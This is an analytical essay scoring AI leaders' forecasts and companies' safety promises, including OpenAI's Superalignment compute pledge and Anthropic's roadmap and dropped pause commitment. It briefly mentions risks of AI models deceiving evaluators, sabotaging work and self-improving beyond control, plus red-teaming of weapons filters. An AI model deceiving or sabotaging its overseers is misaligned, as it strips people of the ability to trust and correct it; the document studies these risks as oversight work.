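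Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, has one of the best records. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander wrote that Kokotajlo's earlier essay *What 2026 Looks Like* could pass for a somewhat garbled history of the four years after its publication. Alexander helped write Kokotajlo's next scenario, so he is not a neutral judge. OpenAI hired Kokotajlo after he published the essay, and he left in 2024.

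In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described an AI takeoff in 2027. They thought 2027 was the most likely single year, but their median dates were later. People often mistake 2027 for their central forecast. Their median dates then moved later. By January 2026, according to FutureSearch, a forecasting company that had worked on the scenario, Kokotajlo's median for a superhuman coder was late 2029 and Eli Lifland's was early 2032. By August 2025, Greenblatt had also become more cautious about very fast progress, noting in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that progress that year had been somewhat faster than the historical trend, but without the very large jumps that had seemed possible.

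The forecasts moved earlier in 2026. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Kokotajlo's median for automated coding forward to mid-2028, and in August the group reported only a slight further change. In November, the *Q3.5 Timelines Update* reported that all of its forecasters thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development. They define this as the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the best human team without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

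Less than three months before METR's report, the chance of such a large speed-up by November was under 4% even in their most aggressive model. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. If METR is right, two of the most careful groups outside the companies badly underestimated the speed-up in 2026.

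Other outsiders still expect a slower course. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 not far below 50%. Tadepalli argues that automating AI research may not lead quickly to superintelligence, because AI could still lack data from other fields. According to Intelligibberish, forecasts on Metaculus in early 2026 put the chance of AGI at 25% by 2029 and 50% by 2033.

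The leaders have therefore not done worse than outsiders on the general pace of AI. Amodei's prediction about code was too early, but in late 2025 most of these forecasters thought his date for powerful AI was far too early, and several have since moved their own forecasts toward it. The outsiders are better at tracking how accurate their forecasts were. Lifland and colleagues published their earlier probabilities, reported how far off their model had been and listed possible reasons. None of the companies has published a comparable review of its chief executive's forecasts.

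### Is it sales talk?

Intelligibberish takes the cynical view that the leaders' predictions are "marketing." It argues that predictions bring headlines and investment, and that when they fail, the leaders make new ones. Greenblatt makes a milder version of this charge, writing that Anthropic has an incentive both to exaggerate progress and to claim that its predictions were basically right.

Amodei said a forecast had come true when it had not. Musk moved his dates closer as xAI competed for funding. He first predicted AI smarter than all humans combined around 2029 or 2030, then superintelligence by 2027, though he may not have meant the same thing by both phrases.

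But a forecast can help raise money and still be correct. Outsiders who dismissed the companies' claims as hype did badly in 2026. Mowshowitz asked why people had needed METR's report to believe what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying about their own progress. Pachocki also warned that his dates might be quite wrong, which would be unusual in a sales pitch.

Some insiders give reasons for their predictions, and examining those reasons is much more useful than arguing about motives. In October 2026, Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, moved his expected date for AI that can fully improve itself from 2028 to 2027, according to NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027*. Clark cited recent mathematical results and a test in which AI designed experiments more cheaply than human experts. The test had only eight tasks and did not measure whether AI could choose a worthwhile problem,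 so critics can argue that he read too much into it.

The same standard should apply to the evidence about Anthropic's acceleration. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reported that Anthropic redacted the most important data from METR's report, saying that the data could help competitors. That may be true, but without the data, outsiders have to take METR's word for a conclusion that makes Anthropic's product look extremely powerful.

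Readers should give less weight to a leader's casual remarks, especially about their own products, than to precise statements in official documents. Greenblatt gives more weight to Anthropic's system cards, the technical reports the company publishes with new models, because more people check them before publication.

### Dangers named in advance

Predictions about danger need separate treatment, because a leader can be right about what AI will do but wrong about what harm will follow. They are also harder to score, since a warning can look mistaken if it persuades people to take precautions that prevent the harm. The statements in this table come from the Future of Life Institute's collection.

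| Who and when | Statement about danger | Deadline | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, 2014 | AI is humanity's "biggest existential threat" | None | Impossible to score |
| Amodei, July 2023 | AI could enable the creation of bioweapons within two to three years | July 2026 | Partly supported by Anthropic's own tests |
| Zuckerberg, 2024 | Deception by AI is among "longer-term theoretical risks" | None | Looks too relaxed |
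| LeCun, 2024 | No need to worry about superintelligence before "a hint of a design" for a system smarter than a house cat | None | Disputed, with no agreed test |
| Amodei, 2025 | AI may eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within five years | 2030 | Open |

Amodei's warning about bioweapons is the best example of a specific danger that a leader named, with a date, before it appeared. In March 2025, twenty months after he gave the warning to Congress, he told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic's models were approaching the level at which they could guide an unskilled person through work that normally takes a doctorate in virology. He thought they might reach it that year. In May, Anthropic applied the protections meant for that level to a new model as a precaution, without having established that the model had reached it. As far as anyone can tell from the company's own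 tests, the timing of his warning was about right. The forecast didn't depend on an attack happening, because he had said that AI "could" enable such weapons.

Zuckerberg's view of deception looks worse now than when he gave it. OpenAI has since asked Apollo Research to look for deception in its models, and companies don't usually bring in outside investigators for a theoretical risk. Hassabis showed better judgement. In 2025 he called deception "incredibly dangerous" and wanted government security institutes to study it.

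LeCun's comparison of AI to a cat is harder to assess because he never said what test would change his mind. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reported that an AI system has since produced a proof for one of mathematics' seven Millennium Prize problems, but LeCun could reply that a cat still understands the physical world better.

The leaders were less specific about the kind of incident that happened in July 2026, the break-in at Hugging Face. Their warnings in the institute's collection concern deception, weapons and the loss of human control in general, and none describes anything like that break-in. Someone who warned about loss of control in 2015 had the right general idea, but a security team could not have used the warning to decide which systems to protect.

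Leaders' probabilities of catastrophe are almost useless for scoring their accuracy. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, told his followers in September 2026 that the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was above 10%. If he meant exactly 10% and people survive, his Brier score will be 0.01, an excellent result whether or not the danger was real. If everyone dies, no one can score the forecast. Such probabilities are better evidence of how seriously someone takes the danger than of how well they can predict it.

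### What ExxonMobil knew

Accurate predictions also don't guarantee that a company will act on them. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes compared the oil company's internal climate forecasts with the warming that followed. They examined more than 100 reports that its scientists produced between 1977 and 2014 and found 12 documents containing projections, according to CNN's *Exxon accurately predicted global warming from 1970s*. Between 63% and 83% of the projections were accurate. On average, the scientists projected warming of about 0.2°C per decade.

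These forecasts were at least as good as those of independent academic and government researchers. Rahmstorf, Supran and Oreskes (2023) told a geoscience conference that the company's scientists also correctly rejected the idea of a coming ice age and predicted when human-caused warming would first become detectable.

ExxonMobil's public statements were quite different from its scientists' predictions. In the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *New study in 'Science' puts a number on what Exxon knew* (2023), Supran accuses the company of exaggerating the uncertainties, criticising climate models and pretending not to know whether human-caused warming would ever be measurable. Its scientists would have had an excellent Brier score, but the public could not have used it to learn what the executives planned to do.

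Scott Alexander, in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* (2023), compared OpenAI to an imaginary ExxonMobil that publishes a wonderful statement about climate change and promises to do everything environmentalists want once the threat becomes real. The company doesn't apologise for its past or change what it is doing now. Alexander thought Altman's essay was also very good, but that it put off the important restraints until an unspecified later date.

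The comparison with ExxonMobil is unfair to AI leaders in one respect. ExxonMobil's executives cast doubt on a danger that their own scientists had measured, while Altman and Amodei have talked publicly about the dangers of AI for years. Outsiders can therefore judge them against their warnings now, instead of waiting decades for internal documents to come out.

A reader of Astral Codex Ten raised a better objection. Oil companies did harm all along by selling oil, but in 2023 OpenAI's models were not yet dangerous enough to kill everyone. A company could sensibly carry on as usual while the risk was low and become careful as it rose, although this would use up time that safety researchers needed. That defence was reasonable when the reader wrote it, but it depends on companies changing their conduct when their research becomes dangerous. After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI can no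 longer say that dangerous research is far away.

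## Have the companies done what they said they would do?

A company's record of keeping promises shows more directly than its forecasts whether its leaders act on the dangers they foresee, because the company largely controls whether it keeps a promise but can miss a forecast through bad luck. Since 2023, the companies have mostly published the documents they promised, but they have done worse on promises that required them to set aside computing power, staff or time.

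### How to check a promise

To check whether a company kept a promise, an outsider needs the original wording, the deadline, evidence of delivery, and a record of any later edits. Companies keep revising their policies, so someone who reads only the latest version may conclude that a company has kept all its promises when it has deleted the ones it didn't keep.

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, Anthropic sorted protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which become stricter as models become more dangerous. It promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4, its first model to need ASL-3 protections. But according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, the policy then in force did not fully define ASL-4.

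Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that a revision in October 2024 had changed how the levels worked. It later added that the current policy did specify which capabilities would require ASL-4. But the 2023 promise had also covered "warning sign evaluations", tests to show that a model was getting close to those capabilities, and the policy did not include them. Anthropic's main list of policy changes left out the deleted promise, although a marked-up copy linked from the same page included it.

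It is fair to say that Anthropic kept part of the promise and withdrew the rest before it was due. Companies can have good reasons for changing a promise, since an outdated safety measure may not protect anyone. But readers can judge those reasons only if the company publishes them alongside the old wording.

### Eight promises to the White House

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. xAI was not among them.

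*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned these commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company limits access to a model's weights to staff who need it. Two researchers independently answered every question for all 16 companies, using what each company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, and the whole team settled the rest.

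OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Meta scored 67%. The average was 53%, and Apple came last with 13%.

| Commitment | Average of 16 companies | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling AI-generated images and sound | 92% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Public reporting | 64% | 71% | 100% | 86% | 71% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% | 75% | 50% | 100% | 75% |
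| Sharing information on risks | 53% | 100% | 100% | 75% | 75% |
| Testing models for dangers | 35% | 100% | 100% | 67% | 67% |
| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 35% | 67% | 0% | 67% | 67% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Protecting model weights | 23% | 67% | 67% | 33% | 0% |

The high score for labelling is misleading because half of the companies made no models that produce images or sound, and they got full marks for having nothing to label. The eight that made such models averaged 84%.

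Companies scored worst on protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues give the average score as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, because they score Palantir 0% in the text and 100% in the tables. Either way, at least ten of the 16 companies had published no adequate evidence of keeping this promise.

OpenAI leads Anthropic by only one question out of 30, and that lead depends on a commitment that has little to do with catastrophe. Anthropic scored zero on the three questions about helping with society's greatest challenges, which covered things like supporting AI research on climate change and cancer, and teaching people about AI. Without those questions, Anthropic would have 24 points out of 27 (89%) and OpenAI 23 (85%).

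A zero on any question means the researchers did not find enough public evidence. The company may still have kept its promise in private, since only one of the eight commitments required public reporting and some security measures need to stay secret. But at least one company had disclosed enough to earn a point for each of the security measures, so the others could probably disclose more.

Scores can also be too high. Wang and colleagues did not use press reports, leaks or outside analysis, so a company could earn a point by describing a programme it barely funded. They gave Meta the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the company from detecting some abuse. The study also can't show whether the promises changed anything, because companies got credit for things they would have done anyway.

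### The frameworks promised at Seoul

In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. More companies had signed by 7 February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

By December 2025, at least ten of the original 16 had published a framework: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI, all listed in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. At most six had not: IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu (now Z.ai). *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written in early 2026 by Williams and Freund of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, counts 12 companies with such frameworks, including some that had not signed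 in Seoul.

Anthropic and OpenAI first published their frameworks in 2023, so neither had to do anything new to meet the deadline. xAI had only a draft ready for the Paris summit and published its full framework in August 2025.

Publishing a framework was also the easiest part of the promise to keep. The signatories also agreed to keep risks below thresholds set in advance and to assign "sufficient resources" to the work, according to ETO AGORA, a database of AI policies. Outsiders can't check the promise about resources unless the companies disclose what they spend. METR says it does not endorse the frameworks it lists, and SaferAI gave low scores to every framework it graded.

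### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

OpenAI once promised a specific amount of resources. *Introducing Superalignment* (5 July 2023) announced a new team led by Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. The goal was to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. OpenAI said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to this problem. It called the team its chief bet, but expected many other teams to contribute.

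This promise was smaller than it sounded, because it covered a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, not a fifth of what it would have later. Suppose OpenAI had provided a quarter of the promised amount each year while its total computing power doubled annually. The work would have received 5% of the total in the first year, 2.5% in the second, 1.25% in the third and about 0.6% in the fourth.

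*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) quotes a source who said OpenAI never told the team how it would calculate the 20%. It might have meant 5% a year, or 1–2% a year for three years and the rest in the fourth. But all six of Kahn's sources said the team never received anything close to 20%. OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter and let researchers ask for more in between, but executives routinely rejected the team's requests. According to the newsletter Tech Brew, The New Yorker reported in 2026 that the team's share was about 1–2%, on the oldest hardware.

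Kahn's sources disagreed about the cause of the shortage. Five said it worsened after the board's failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023, when Sutskever voted against him and then lost his influence in the company. Another said the team had been short of computing power from the start.

Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, ten months after the announcement, and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Holmes reported in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that OpenAI said it had moved the researchers into its wider research organisation. That could have been sensible if it brought safety researchers closer to the people building the models. Altman and Brockman thanked Leike and said that OpenAI would concentrate on rigorous testing and on learning from the models it was developing.

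OpenAI says it is keeping the promise. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told US senators in July 2024 that the company would still devote 20% of its computing resources to safety-related research over several years, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). Altman wrote the next day that the 20% was for "safety efforts across the entire company", NDTV reported.

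OpenAI is right that it never reserved the full amount for one team. But Altman's version is much broader than the original, which was about aligning superintelligence. Safety efforts across the company could include filters for ChatGPT. In the 2023 announcement, OpenAI said the new team's work would be in addition to its existing work on the safety of products like ChatGPT. If it now counts that existing work towards the 20%, it can keep the promise without doing anything extra.

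Strictly speaking, nobody can say that OpenAI has broken the promise until July 2027. Even if research on aligning superintelligence received only 1.5% of the 2023 amount of computing power in each of the first three years, OpenAI could still keep the promise by providing the remaining 15.5% in the fourth, which would probably be a small part of the computing power it now has. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing a running total. Until it does, the fact that it refused computing power to its "chief" research bet and then closed the team is good evidence that its leaders did not give this work the priority they had announced.

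There may be a similar gap between a more recent promise and what OpenAI has done. On 12 September 2026, Altman pledged that OpenAI would match Anthropic's offer to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research and three other groups, but gave them only the access each evaluation needs. Zvi argues that this falls short of the pledge. OpenAI calls the agreements a first phase, so it may still keep the pledge, but it did not mention the pledge when it announced them.

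### Anthropic's public log

Anthropic has published a more detailed record of its own promises. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the version that took effect in February, introduced the Frontier Safety Roadmap. The roadmap's goals are non-binding, but Anthropic said it would openly grade its progress towards them. It logs every change to the roadmap and keeps the old wording in *Previous goals*.

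The log runs from 2 April to 19 October 2026. By the end, Anthropic had finished with five goals, which contained eight promises.

| Promise | Target date | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose and start ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | Two projects under way by 2 April | Met |
| Write a report on keeping customers' data | 1 April | Finished on 29 March | Met |
| Set a new goal based on that report | Six weeks after the report | Decided on 5 May not to | Dropped |
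| Publish proposals for policymakers | 1 July | Published on 10 June | Met |
| Explore extreme security, phase 1 | 15 May, then 30 September | Built prototypes, with little work on physical security | Delayed, then met in part |
| Build a prototype that traces outputs to a particular model | 30 September | Prototype running on live systems | Met |
| Beat outside hackers at finding flaws in safeguards | 1 January 2027 | Finished on 6 October 2026 | Met early |
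| Check Claude's training and behaviour against its Constitution | 1 October 2026 | Did much of it, then withdrew the goal | Retired without a replacement |

The clearest success was in red-teaming, which means attacking your own safeguards to find their weaknesses. Anthropic pays outsiders to look for ways around the filters that stop its models from helping with biological weapons. It built an automated system to do the same, and compared its results with theirs in 24 tests, covering eight questions on each of three generations of filters. The automated system beat the best human entry in 23 tests and tied in the other. It needed one or two days, while the human contests took weeks or months.

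Anthropic had set a fairly specific test for this goal months earlier and said it was only moderately confident of passing. The goal covered filters for both chemical and biological weapons, but the comparison Anthropic described used only the biological weapons filters.

The policy proposals were also on time. Anthropic published them on 10 June, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic wants tougher AI rules*, but didn't log them until 8 July, a week after the deadline. Someone who relied only on the log could have wrongly marked them late.

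In its extreme-security project, Anthropic explored what its work would be like on isolated networks behind strict physical protections. In April, it gave itself about six weeks to list the necessary components and estimate costs and timelines. Ten days before the deadline, it postponed it to the end of September so staff could work on more ordinary security improvements. It also said it doubted isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years.

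That may have been the right choice, since thieves usually look for the easiest way in. But Anthropic thinks AI might be able to do the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, so the delay used up much of the time it expected to have.

In October, Anthropic said it had "broadly achieved the substantive components" of the project. Staff had built prototype environments to measure how much the restrictions would reduce productivity, but had not focused on the corresponding physical controls. A lenient grader could call this a full success, because the first phase required only the list and the estimates. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company has since set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models.

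Saved copies of the roadmap can also mislead. In the May copy, Anthropic gave the new deadline as 15 September in one place, a mistake it corrected in late July. Anyone who had noted the earlier date might have thought the project had slipped twice.

### The goals that Anthropic dropped or retired

Anthropic promises some customers that it will not store their data, which makes misuse of a model harder to notice. It finished its internal report on this problem on time. In its summary of the goal, Anthropic had said it would then set new goals based on the report, but the detailed version also allowed it to announce that it wouldn't. It announced that it would not set new goals and marked the whole goal as completed.

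Anthropic said it was already working on a major project to improve its practices and a public deadline would not help. It may be right about this project, but the roadmap is meant to push difficult work forward by setting public deadlines. Without a public deadline, outsiders can't tell whether the project is late.

The retired alignment goal is more important. Anthropic's Constitution for Claude describes how the model should behave and which principles it should follow. By 1 October, the company was supposed to be checking a representative sample of its training data against this document, assessing Claude's behaviour, and testing those assessments on models it had deliberately misaligned.

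Anthropic did much of this. It kept the Constitution public, used interpretability in its assessments, and tested its methods on misaligned models, though less extensively than it had intended. It checked a sample of the training data but found nothing that existing reviews had missed, so it stopped making these checks routinely. On 19 October it retired the goal while it considered which alignment goals would be most effective.

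A company should be able to stop running a useless check, but finding nothing can mean either that the data is clean or that the check is weak. Anthropic did not say how it determined which was true. It still expects to have consistent alignment audits in place by the time AI can automate the work of large research teams. Alignment is one of the roadmap's four main subjects, but the roadmap no longer has a dated goal for putting those audits in place.

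Anthropic had already loosened the goal slightly in July, though it called this a clarification. It originally promised to update the public Constitution within 90 days of changing the internal one. Under the new wording, the 90 days begin when Anthropic starts using a model trained on the changes, which will usually be later.

### How the success rate depends on the counting

With so few promises, the success rate depends heavily on what counts as one and what counts as keeping it.

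| Counting rule | Promises kept | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own verdicts on the five goals | 4 of 5 | 80% |
| Eight promises, with half a point for each one met in part | 6 of 8 | 75% |
| Eight promises, counting only those met in full | 5 of 8 | 63% |
| The same, but only promises due by 19 October | 4 of 7 | 57% |
| The same, without starting the security projects and writing the data report | 2 of 5 | 40% |

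The half points are for the extreme-security project and the retired alignment goal. Someone who accepts that Anthropic was free not to set a new goal on customers' data would count six instead of five of the eight promises as fully kept.

The fairest single figure is 57%, although one different verdict would move it by 14 percentage points. This figure leaves out the red-teaming goal, which Anthropic met almost three months early. Two other goals have the same deadline of 1 January 2027, and Anthropic has not announced that it has met either. Counting goals as soon as they are met, but ignoring unfinished ones until they are due, would overstate the success rate.

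A high rate of kept promises would not necessarily be a good sign either, because a company can keep every promise by making only easy ones. Anthropic said it was highly confident of writing its data report and starting its security projects, and it did both. It had only moderate confidence in its red-teaming goal and in parts of its alignment goal, and it met one and retired the other. The less certain goals are better evidence of a company's ability to carry out a plan, because it could easily fail to meet them.

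Outsiders can check some of the remaining goals more easily than others. By 1 January, Anthropic wants to have an AI system that can investigate some cyberattacks with little or no human help, and central records of all its critical AI development. By July 2027, it wants to complete "a strong majority" of a list of security improvements, which leaves Anthropic to decide how many count as a strong majority.

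Anthropic has also promised a policy proposal on independent evaluators by 15 December 2026, and one on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027. It can satisfy the January promise by explaining why it decided not to publish a proposal, so a grader should decide now whether an explanation would count.

### Who should do the grading?

Anthropic argues that public goals act as a "forcing function". Safety work often needs several departments to cooperate and can conflict with commercial priorities, so a public deadline gives managers a reason not to put it off. Anthropic says its earlier policy had this effect on its ASL-3 protections. In the same February revision, which also dropped its promise to pause, it said it would try not to weaken goals simply because it could not achieve them.

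Williams and Freund were initially rather negative about the new policy but came to see the roadmap as valuable. Anthropic had previously promised to meet broad standards for more dangerous models without defining those standards or explaining in detail how it would meet them. The roadmap's specific goals for the next few months make it easier to judge whether Anthropic's plans are realistic. Williams and Freund hope other companies will publish roadmaps too.

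Their main objection is that Anthropic is "grading its own homework", because it sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. An outside party reviews each year whether Anthropic has followed the main procedures in its policy, but that is different from judging whether a prototype was good enough. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi calls the policy a plan of action rather than a set of commitments, because Anthropic can change so much of it.

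The log gives some reason to trust Anthropic's grading. The company volunteered that it had tested its alignment methods less than it intended and had done little on physical security. Outsiders might never have found out about either. But Anthropic also marked the data goal as completed after dropping part of it, and nobody outside the company has confirmed the red-teaming result. It would still be unfair to rate Anthropic below a company that publishes no log just because Anthropic's failures are easier to find.

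Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could commit a minimum number of staff or amount of money to the roadmap's goals. OpenAI's 20% pledge shows that such a commitment would also need a fixed method of calculation and regular public totals. Anthropic has agreed to host independent evaluators, and it could deal with the grading problem by asking them to read the unredacted roadmap and publish their own verdict on each goal.

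## Is a company planning badly if it drops its promise to pause?

A company that drops its promise to pause isn't necessarily planning badly. A promise it would break under pressure protects nobody, and withdrawing it openly is better than ignoring it when the time comes to pause. But a pause commitment covers the worst case in a safety framework, when a model is ready before its protections are, and a company that removes the commitment still needs a plan for that case. Anthropic dropped its commitment in February 2026, in the revision that introduced the Frontier Safety Roadmap. It gave good reasons for not promising to stop alone, but it has been much less clear about what would make it stop at all.

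### How Anthropic's promise changed

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if a model was going to reach the next danger level before the matching protections were ready. Williams and Freund, who compared the texts, point out that even this version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help to stop it. In October 2024, Anthropic widened the exception to cover cases where another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic said it would then press the US government to regulate.

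| Version | When Anthropic said it would hold back | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Protections are not ready for the next danger level | An extreme emergency caused by a reckless developer |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Protections are not ready for a capability threshold | Another developer passes a threshold without equivalent protections |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Anthropic has a clear lead, or all its close competitors have contained the risk | No duty to delay in other cases |
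| 3.4, July 2026 | The same two cases | Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" in others |

The escape clause in Anthropic's promise to pause was in a footnote, so many readers took the promise to be unconditional. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with strong protections and could lower them if competitors did not match them. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), it begins with weaker protections and will strengthen them if competitors do the same or if it is clearly ahead. It has not lowered any protection already in place.

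Anthropic must still delay in two cases, but there is a large gap between them. Its duty as leader ends once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Its other duty applies only if it has strong evidence that every competitor with a comparable model can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. If Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI all had comparable models and only xAI's protections were weak, neither duty would apply. The industry in 2026 looks more like this example than like either case.

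Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) contains the sentence about strongly considering a pause. Anthropic first added similar wording in April and called it a clarification, saying that version 3.0 had never stopped it from pausing. That is true, but any company is free to pause. A promise is useful to outsiders because they can learn from it when the company will pause.

Anthropic has also raised its threshold for automated AI research. A model crossed the lower of the two old thresholds if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, and the company then had to explain how it had reduced the risks of misalignment to an acceptable level. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but admitted that a crossing was getting harder to rule out and that the judgement was more subjective than it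 would like. Two weeks later it abolished the threshold and kept only a higher one. The timing looks bad, although Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 and had begun work on the new policy about a year earlier.

A model now reaches the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost, or if AI seems to have doubled the pace of progress. Doubling is a demanding test because if a normal year multiplies the effective computing power behind a model by 9, a year at double the pace multiplies it by $9^2$, or 81.

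In July Anthropic added that the threshold would not count as crossed if AI had greatly sped up progress but other factors had slowed it, leaving the overall pace unchanged. This makes some sense, because Anthropic wants to detect runaway self-improvement. But if AI had doubled the pace in that way, about half of the company's progress would come from AI, and flaws could still pass from one model to the next. Even with this exception, METR's November estimate that progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as before would put the company close to the threshold.

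### The other companies

According to Axios, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers concluded in July that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause. The reviewers called this "moving the goalposts".

Google DeepMind's framework once said the company "would put on hold" further work if a model reached a threshold before its protections were ready. The current version has no such pledge. Meta's earlier framework had a "Stop" trigger for the most dangerous models, but the company has since removed it.

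OpenAI has kept more of its commitment. Its Preparedness Framework still requires it to halt development of a model at the Critical level until it has specified safeguards. But the framework lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, which is similar to Anthropic's old escape clause. OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August, so it could drop either rule.

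### Anthropic's case for the change

Anthropic's main argument is that the danger depends on what all developers do. It argues that if one developer pauses while the others carry on, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of version 3.0, has defended it in more detail, speaking for himself. He thinks some companies close behind Anthropic would see a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity, because it would look alarmist and they would find it easier to raise money and recruit. He also thinks a company that is winning can propose a slowdown more credibly than one that has dropped out, just as the stronger player in a chess game can more credibly offer a draw.

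Karnofsky's other main argument is that the old policy made it harder for staff to be honest about risk. Declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold could have forced Anthropic to stop for a long time, with little obvious benefit to the public. He says this put enormous pressure on staff to find that models were below the threshold or that protections were on track. He felt that pressure himself, though he does not think staff made unreasonable decisions. He expects them to find it easier to report a high risk now that doing so would not automatically force a pause.

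This is a serious point, because a pause commitment works only if someone is willing to say that its conditions have been met. But a company could keep the commitment and take that decision away from the people who would suffer from a pause. For example, an outside body could decide whether a model had crossed the threshold.

Karnofsky also describes a wide grey zone in which a company can no longer show that a model is safe but cannot convince others that it is dangerous. His example is Anthropic, which applied ASL-3 protections as a precaution in May 2025. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. If it had stopped work in May 2025 to raise the alarm, it would have had little evidence to show anyone.

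Anthropic had run into problems with testing before. Its first policy called for a sixfold buffer, so that tests would detect a dangerous ability well before a model was large enough to have it. In its review of the policy's first year, the company admitted that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish that buffer. It then dropped the figure because its methods could not support such predictions with confidence.

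Some of the old requirements also seemed impossible to meet in time. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that models would reach the higher thresholds within two years, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to protect the weights against state-backed thieves by then without pausing, perhaps for years. He thinks people work harder towards a target they believe they can reach, and he contrasts weight security with the filters against weapons misuse, a difficult but achievable goal that got many departments working together.

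Williams and Freund reduce the choice to three options. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, kept it and used the escape clause later, or dropped it and explained why. They prefer the last. They had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, so they considered dropping the promise a smaller loss than other critics did.

### What the critics say

The most obvious criticism is that Anthropic should have foreseen this, because competition between AI companies was already well known in 2023. *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal, describes a scheme in which a developer pauses some of its work if its model fails a dangerous-capability test. Other developers, once notified, pause related work too. They all resume only after analysing the danger and putting precautions in place. The simplest version is voluntary and relies on public pressure.

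Anthropic foresaw the problem, since its escape clause covered it, but prepared for it badly. It treated a careless competitor as a remote emergency, though such competitors were normal in the industry, and it had no plan for getting others to pause. Karnofsky admits that he overestimated both the political will to regulate AI and how much tests would reveal. When he helped develop such policies in 2023, hopes of regulation were near their peak, and he expected companies to object to any requirements they could not meet. He says a pause by one company was never a main goal of these policies, but accepts that Anthropic gave the impression of a binding commitment.

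Some people now trust Anthropic's other promises less because the company let them believe that its promise to pause was firmer than it was. A researcher who joined Anthropic because of that promise, or a legislator who thought it made a law less urgent, had relied on a commitment that the company could cancel under a footnote.

Competitors may also copy Anthropic's removal of the pause commitment, and they could do so without copying the Risk Reports it introduced to compensate. Williams and Freund count 11 companies that adopted frameworks after Anthropic did, many of them modelled on its policy. The July findings on other companies do not show that this has happened, since those companies had their own reasons to loosen their rules.

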